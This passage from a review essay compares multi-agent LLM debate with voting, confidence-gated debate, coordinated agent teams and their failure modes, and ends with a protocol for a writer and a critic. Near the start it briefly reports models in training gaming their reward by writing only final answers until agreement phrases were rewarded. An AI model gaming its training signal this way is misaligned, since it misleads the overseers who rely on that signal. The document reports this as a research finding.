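The combined method beat the vote by about 2 points. Confidence itself seems to have contributed, since training the models only to pick the best answer helped less. But the vote used five answers, while the combined method used ten candidates, twenty revisions and additional training. Zhu and colleagues did not test a vote over 30 answers or a vote weighted by each answer's trained confidence, either of which might have closed the gap without any exchange.

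During training, the models also took the shortcut of writing only a final answer, without discussing their peers' reasoning, until the researchers rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think". The arguments may therefore have contributed little to accuracy.

### When one right answer can beat a majority

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proves that debate can be right more often than a vote on the first answers. As in Estornell and Liu's account, each instance infers an underlying idea from the responses it reads. The proof requires at least one first response that fits the right idea better than any wrong one. It also assumes some technical conditions, and that an instance's next response depends only on the idea it has inferred.

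Suppose an instance starts with even odds between the right idea and a wrong one, then reads four responses. Three are wrong, and each doubles the odds of the wrong idea. The fourth is right and multiplies the odds of the right idea by ten. The odds are then 10 to 8 for the right idea, although a vote among the responses would have gone three to one against it. If the right response had only doubled the odds, they would be 4 to 1 for the wrong idea.

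In Hao and colleagues' experiment with chosen peers, one correct peer rarely outweighed three wrong ones, which suggests that right answers to exam questions seldom have this much influence. A program that passes a test, or a proof step that anyone can verify, has a better chance of outweighing several wrong answers.

### Exchanges only where the model is unsure

Adding instances to every question takes a lot of computation. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), going from one instance to seven multiplied the tokens generated by 4.5 to 5.8. Accuracy rose from 90.8 to 92.6 per cent on MMLU but did not improve on the other three tests.

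Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, start with a single instance, the leader, and call others only if its answer looks uncertain:

1. The leader answers, and a program looks up the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of the final answer.
2. If the least likely token has a high enough probability and the model was not torn between many alternatives at any point, the program accepts the answer.
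3. Otherwise a critic attacks the solution and the leader revises it.
4. If the new answer still looks uncertain, another instance offers hints, and after that a further one acts as an expert. Neither may give the answer.

The table shows the percentage of right answers on MATH-500 and the average number of tokens per problem.

| Method | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Tokens | GPT-4.1 mini | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
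| One answer | 80.0 | 700 | 73.0 | 1,000 |
| Vote over seven | 86.4 | 5,200 | 73.8 | 7,300 |
| Debate among three | 74.8 | 11,800 | 73.8 | 16,100 |
| Exchange only if unsure | 87.2 | 1,100 | 74.2 | 1,800 |

The selective method matched the vote using about a fifth to a quarter of the tokens. With GPT-4.1 mini, about 23 per cent of the problems led to an exchange. If each exchange took 3,500 extra tokens, the average would rise by about 800 tokens per problem, which fits the table.

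The savings are clearer than the gains in accuracy. With GPT-4.1 mini, all four methods scored within 1.2 points of one another, which could be chance on 500 problems. Yoa and colleagues also ran the selective method five times with Gemini and took a vote, which scored 88.0 per cent using 5,400 tokens. The ordinary vote solved eight fewer problems using 5,200. Oddly, GPT-4.1 mini did better on a set of only the hardest problems (79.8 per cent) than on MATH-500, which includes easier ones. The prompt required a plain number as the answer, which does not suit every problem, so some of the errors may be in format.

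The method cannot catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence. Among answers whose least likely token had a probability of at least 0.99, 14.5 per cent were still wrong, and no critic saw them. *ARMOR-MAD*, from June 2026, instead uses independent first answers to decide whether to hold a debate, but this misses errors that all the instances share.

### Longer tasks with tools

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested groups of agents on tasks that require many steps and tools, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some groups, three agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In others, a coordinator divided the work and checked the results. The table gives a single agent's success rate and the relative change with each kind of group.

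| Task | Single agent | Separate agents | With a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Terminal commands | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Agents can split financial analysis well, because one can read company filings while another follows the news, but they can't split crafting well. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the blocks and crafts the item, whereas the groups gave these steps to different agents and spent their budget on coordination. Agents that debated as equals did best on web research (+9 per cent) and office tasks (+6 per cent), but their crafting performance fell by 42 per cent.

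Even on financial analysis, separate agents achieved about 70 per cent of the coordinator's gain without reading one another's work. The token budgets also seem to have been unequal. Kim and colleagues describe them as matched, but they report that groups with a coordinator had almost the same overall success rate as the single agent and about a third of its success per token, so the groups must have used about three times as many tokens. Under the rule in *PACE*, the losses on crafting still count against the groups, but the gain on financial analysis does not prove that coordination was better than giving one agent more tokens.

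Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This is plausible, since a strong agent leaves less to correct, but the statistical support is weaker than they suggest. The threshold depends on how the benefit of extra agents changes with the single agent's score, and that relationship was no longer significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis accounted for correlation between results from the same benchmark. The result that remained significant shows only that groups score higher on tasks where a single agent also scores higher.

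Their figure of 17.2 for how much separate agents amplify errors also needs careful interpretation, because it is an estimate of extra work based on the transcripts. The share of failed tasks rose by a factor of about 1.2, from 53.4 to 63.0 per cent.

### How groups of agents fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 transcripts from seven popular programs for running groups of agents. From a close reading of 150 of them, they identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review, gives these approximate shares:

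- Faulty specification, such as unclear roles or no rule for stopping, accounted for 42 per cent of failures.
- Misalignment between agents, such as conflicting assumptions or information that one agent did not pass on, accounted for 37 per cent.
- Poor checking, such as accepting bad work or stopping too early, accounted for the remaining 21 per cent.

These are shares of observed failures, so they do not measure how often a group fails. Many of the specification failures resemble CAMEL's flipped roles and endless goodbyes, which better instructions and stopping rules can reduce. But according to the review, small prompt changes were not enough to fix the failures in general.

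*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged messages over several rounds. Wrong first answers mattered less than the group's failure to correct them or to reach a sound decision. Many problems began when agents first read each other's responses. The paper recommends verifying evidence, preserving minority answers and checking again before the group finalises its decision.

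### Do newer models change the picture?

Kim and colleagues repeated the web research task with three models released after those in their main study. GPT-5.2 succeeded 45 per cent of the time alone and 48 per cent in its best group. Gemini 3 Pro went from 36 to 50 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34 to 48. Both Gemini models gained more than the 9 per cent average in the main study. Gemini 3 Pro agents working separately reached only 40 per cent, so some exchange between them seems to have helped. Using a formula fitted to the older models, Kim and colleagues had wrongly predicted that all three models would do best in groups with both a coordinator and direct messages between agents.

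These models are about a year old, and no comparable test covers the leading models of late 2026. A stronger single agent leaves less room for improvement on a given task but makes harder tasks worth attempting.

The best group size may also change with the token budget. Kim and colleagues warn that reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents, but their trials averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens. OpenAI's agents produced 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, or 13 million each if 10,000 agents did the work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that groups of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent when building web applications. This result covers only token use, so a larger group might still produce better software.

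### A protocol for a writer and a critic

The following protocol combines the best-supported measures. Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the working days between two dates.

1. **Set the task and the limits.** A person writes down what the function must do, which instance writes, which one criticises, when the work counts as finished and how many tokens the pair may use. In Cemri and colleagues' transcripts, missing rules of this kind were the largest source of failure.

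2. **Write first drafts independently.** Both instances draft the function before either sees the other's work. This gives the pair two chances at a sound approach, and Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that a more varied start can help. The program keeps both drafts, so that a correct one is not lost if its author later gives way.

3. **Run an external check.** The program runs both drafts on a set of tests and passes the better one to the writer. In the planning experiments, an exact checker helped much more than a model critic. If a draft passes every test, the program can stop here, as Yoa and colleagues' method does when an answer looks reliable. Where no external check exists, it can stop if the drafts agree, though both may share an error.

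4. **Require objections that name a checkable fault.** "The logic seems fragile" is not enough. The critic has to write something like "From Friday to the following Monday the function returns 3, but the specification requires 1", and the program runs that case. It discards the objection if the function in fact returns 1. Naming the first error helped GPT-4 on Blocksworld, while false objections led it to discard correct work. The debater prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) takes a similar approach. It ranks "decisive tests that flip the result if they fail" first and penalises repetition.

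5. **Revise, but keep the best version.** The writer may reject an objection if it gives a reason. The program replaces the saved draft only if the revision passes more tests and fails none that the old draft passed. Without a safeguard of this kind, revision halved GPT-3.5's score on CommonsenseQA.

6. **Limit the rounds.** Without an external check, one round is a sensible limit, because Ferreira and colleagues found that almost all of debate's gain came from the first exchange. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two different models that exchanged feedback once beat their own single answers in 19 of 21 settings. They beat a model that reflected on its own answer in only 9. With tests to measure progress, the pair can continue for perhaps ten rounds.

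7. **Stop if the critic repeats itself.** The program turns each set of objections into an embedding eₜ and computes

   sₜ = max[cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁), cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₂)]

It ends the exchange if sₜ exceeds a cutoff three times running. Maiti and colleagues' loop detector also required three steps in a row. Looking two turns back catches the alternation that Wang and colleagues found in paraphrases. The test compares objections, not drafts, because successive drafts of one function always look alike. If a useful set of objections exceeds the cutoff by chance 10 per cent of the time, and the chances are independent, three in a row will do so 0.1 per cent of the time. The cutoff has to come from human-labelled transcripts of similar tasks.

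8. **Give a single instance the same number of tokens.** Suppose the task takes 500 tokens to read, a draft takes 2,000 to write and a set of objections takes 500. Two first drafts and two rounds of criticism then use 21,000 tokens, including what the instances read. A fresh draft uses 2,500, so the same budget pays for eight independent drafts, from which the program keeps the one that passes the most tests. In another run, one instance should revise its own work using the test results. A person then compares the methods on many tasks, with a second set of tests that no instance has seen, because a function can pass the first set and still be wrong. If either single-instance method does as well as the pair, the critic isn't worth its cost.
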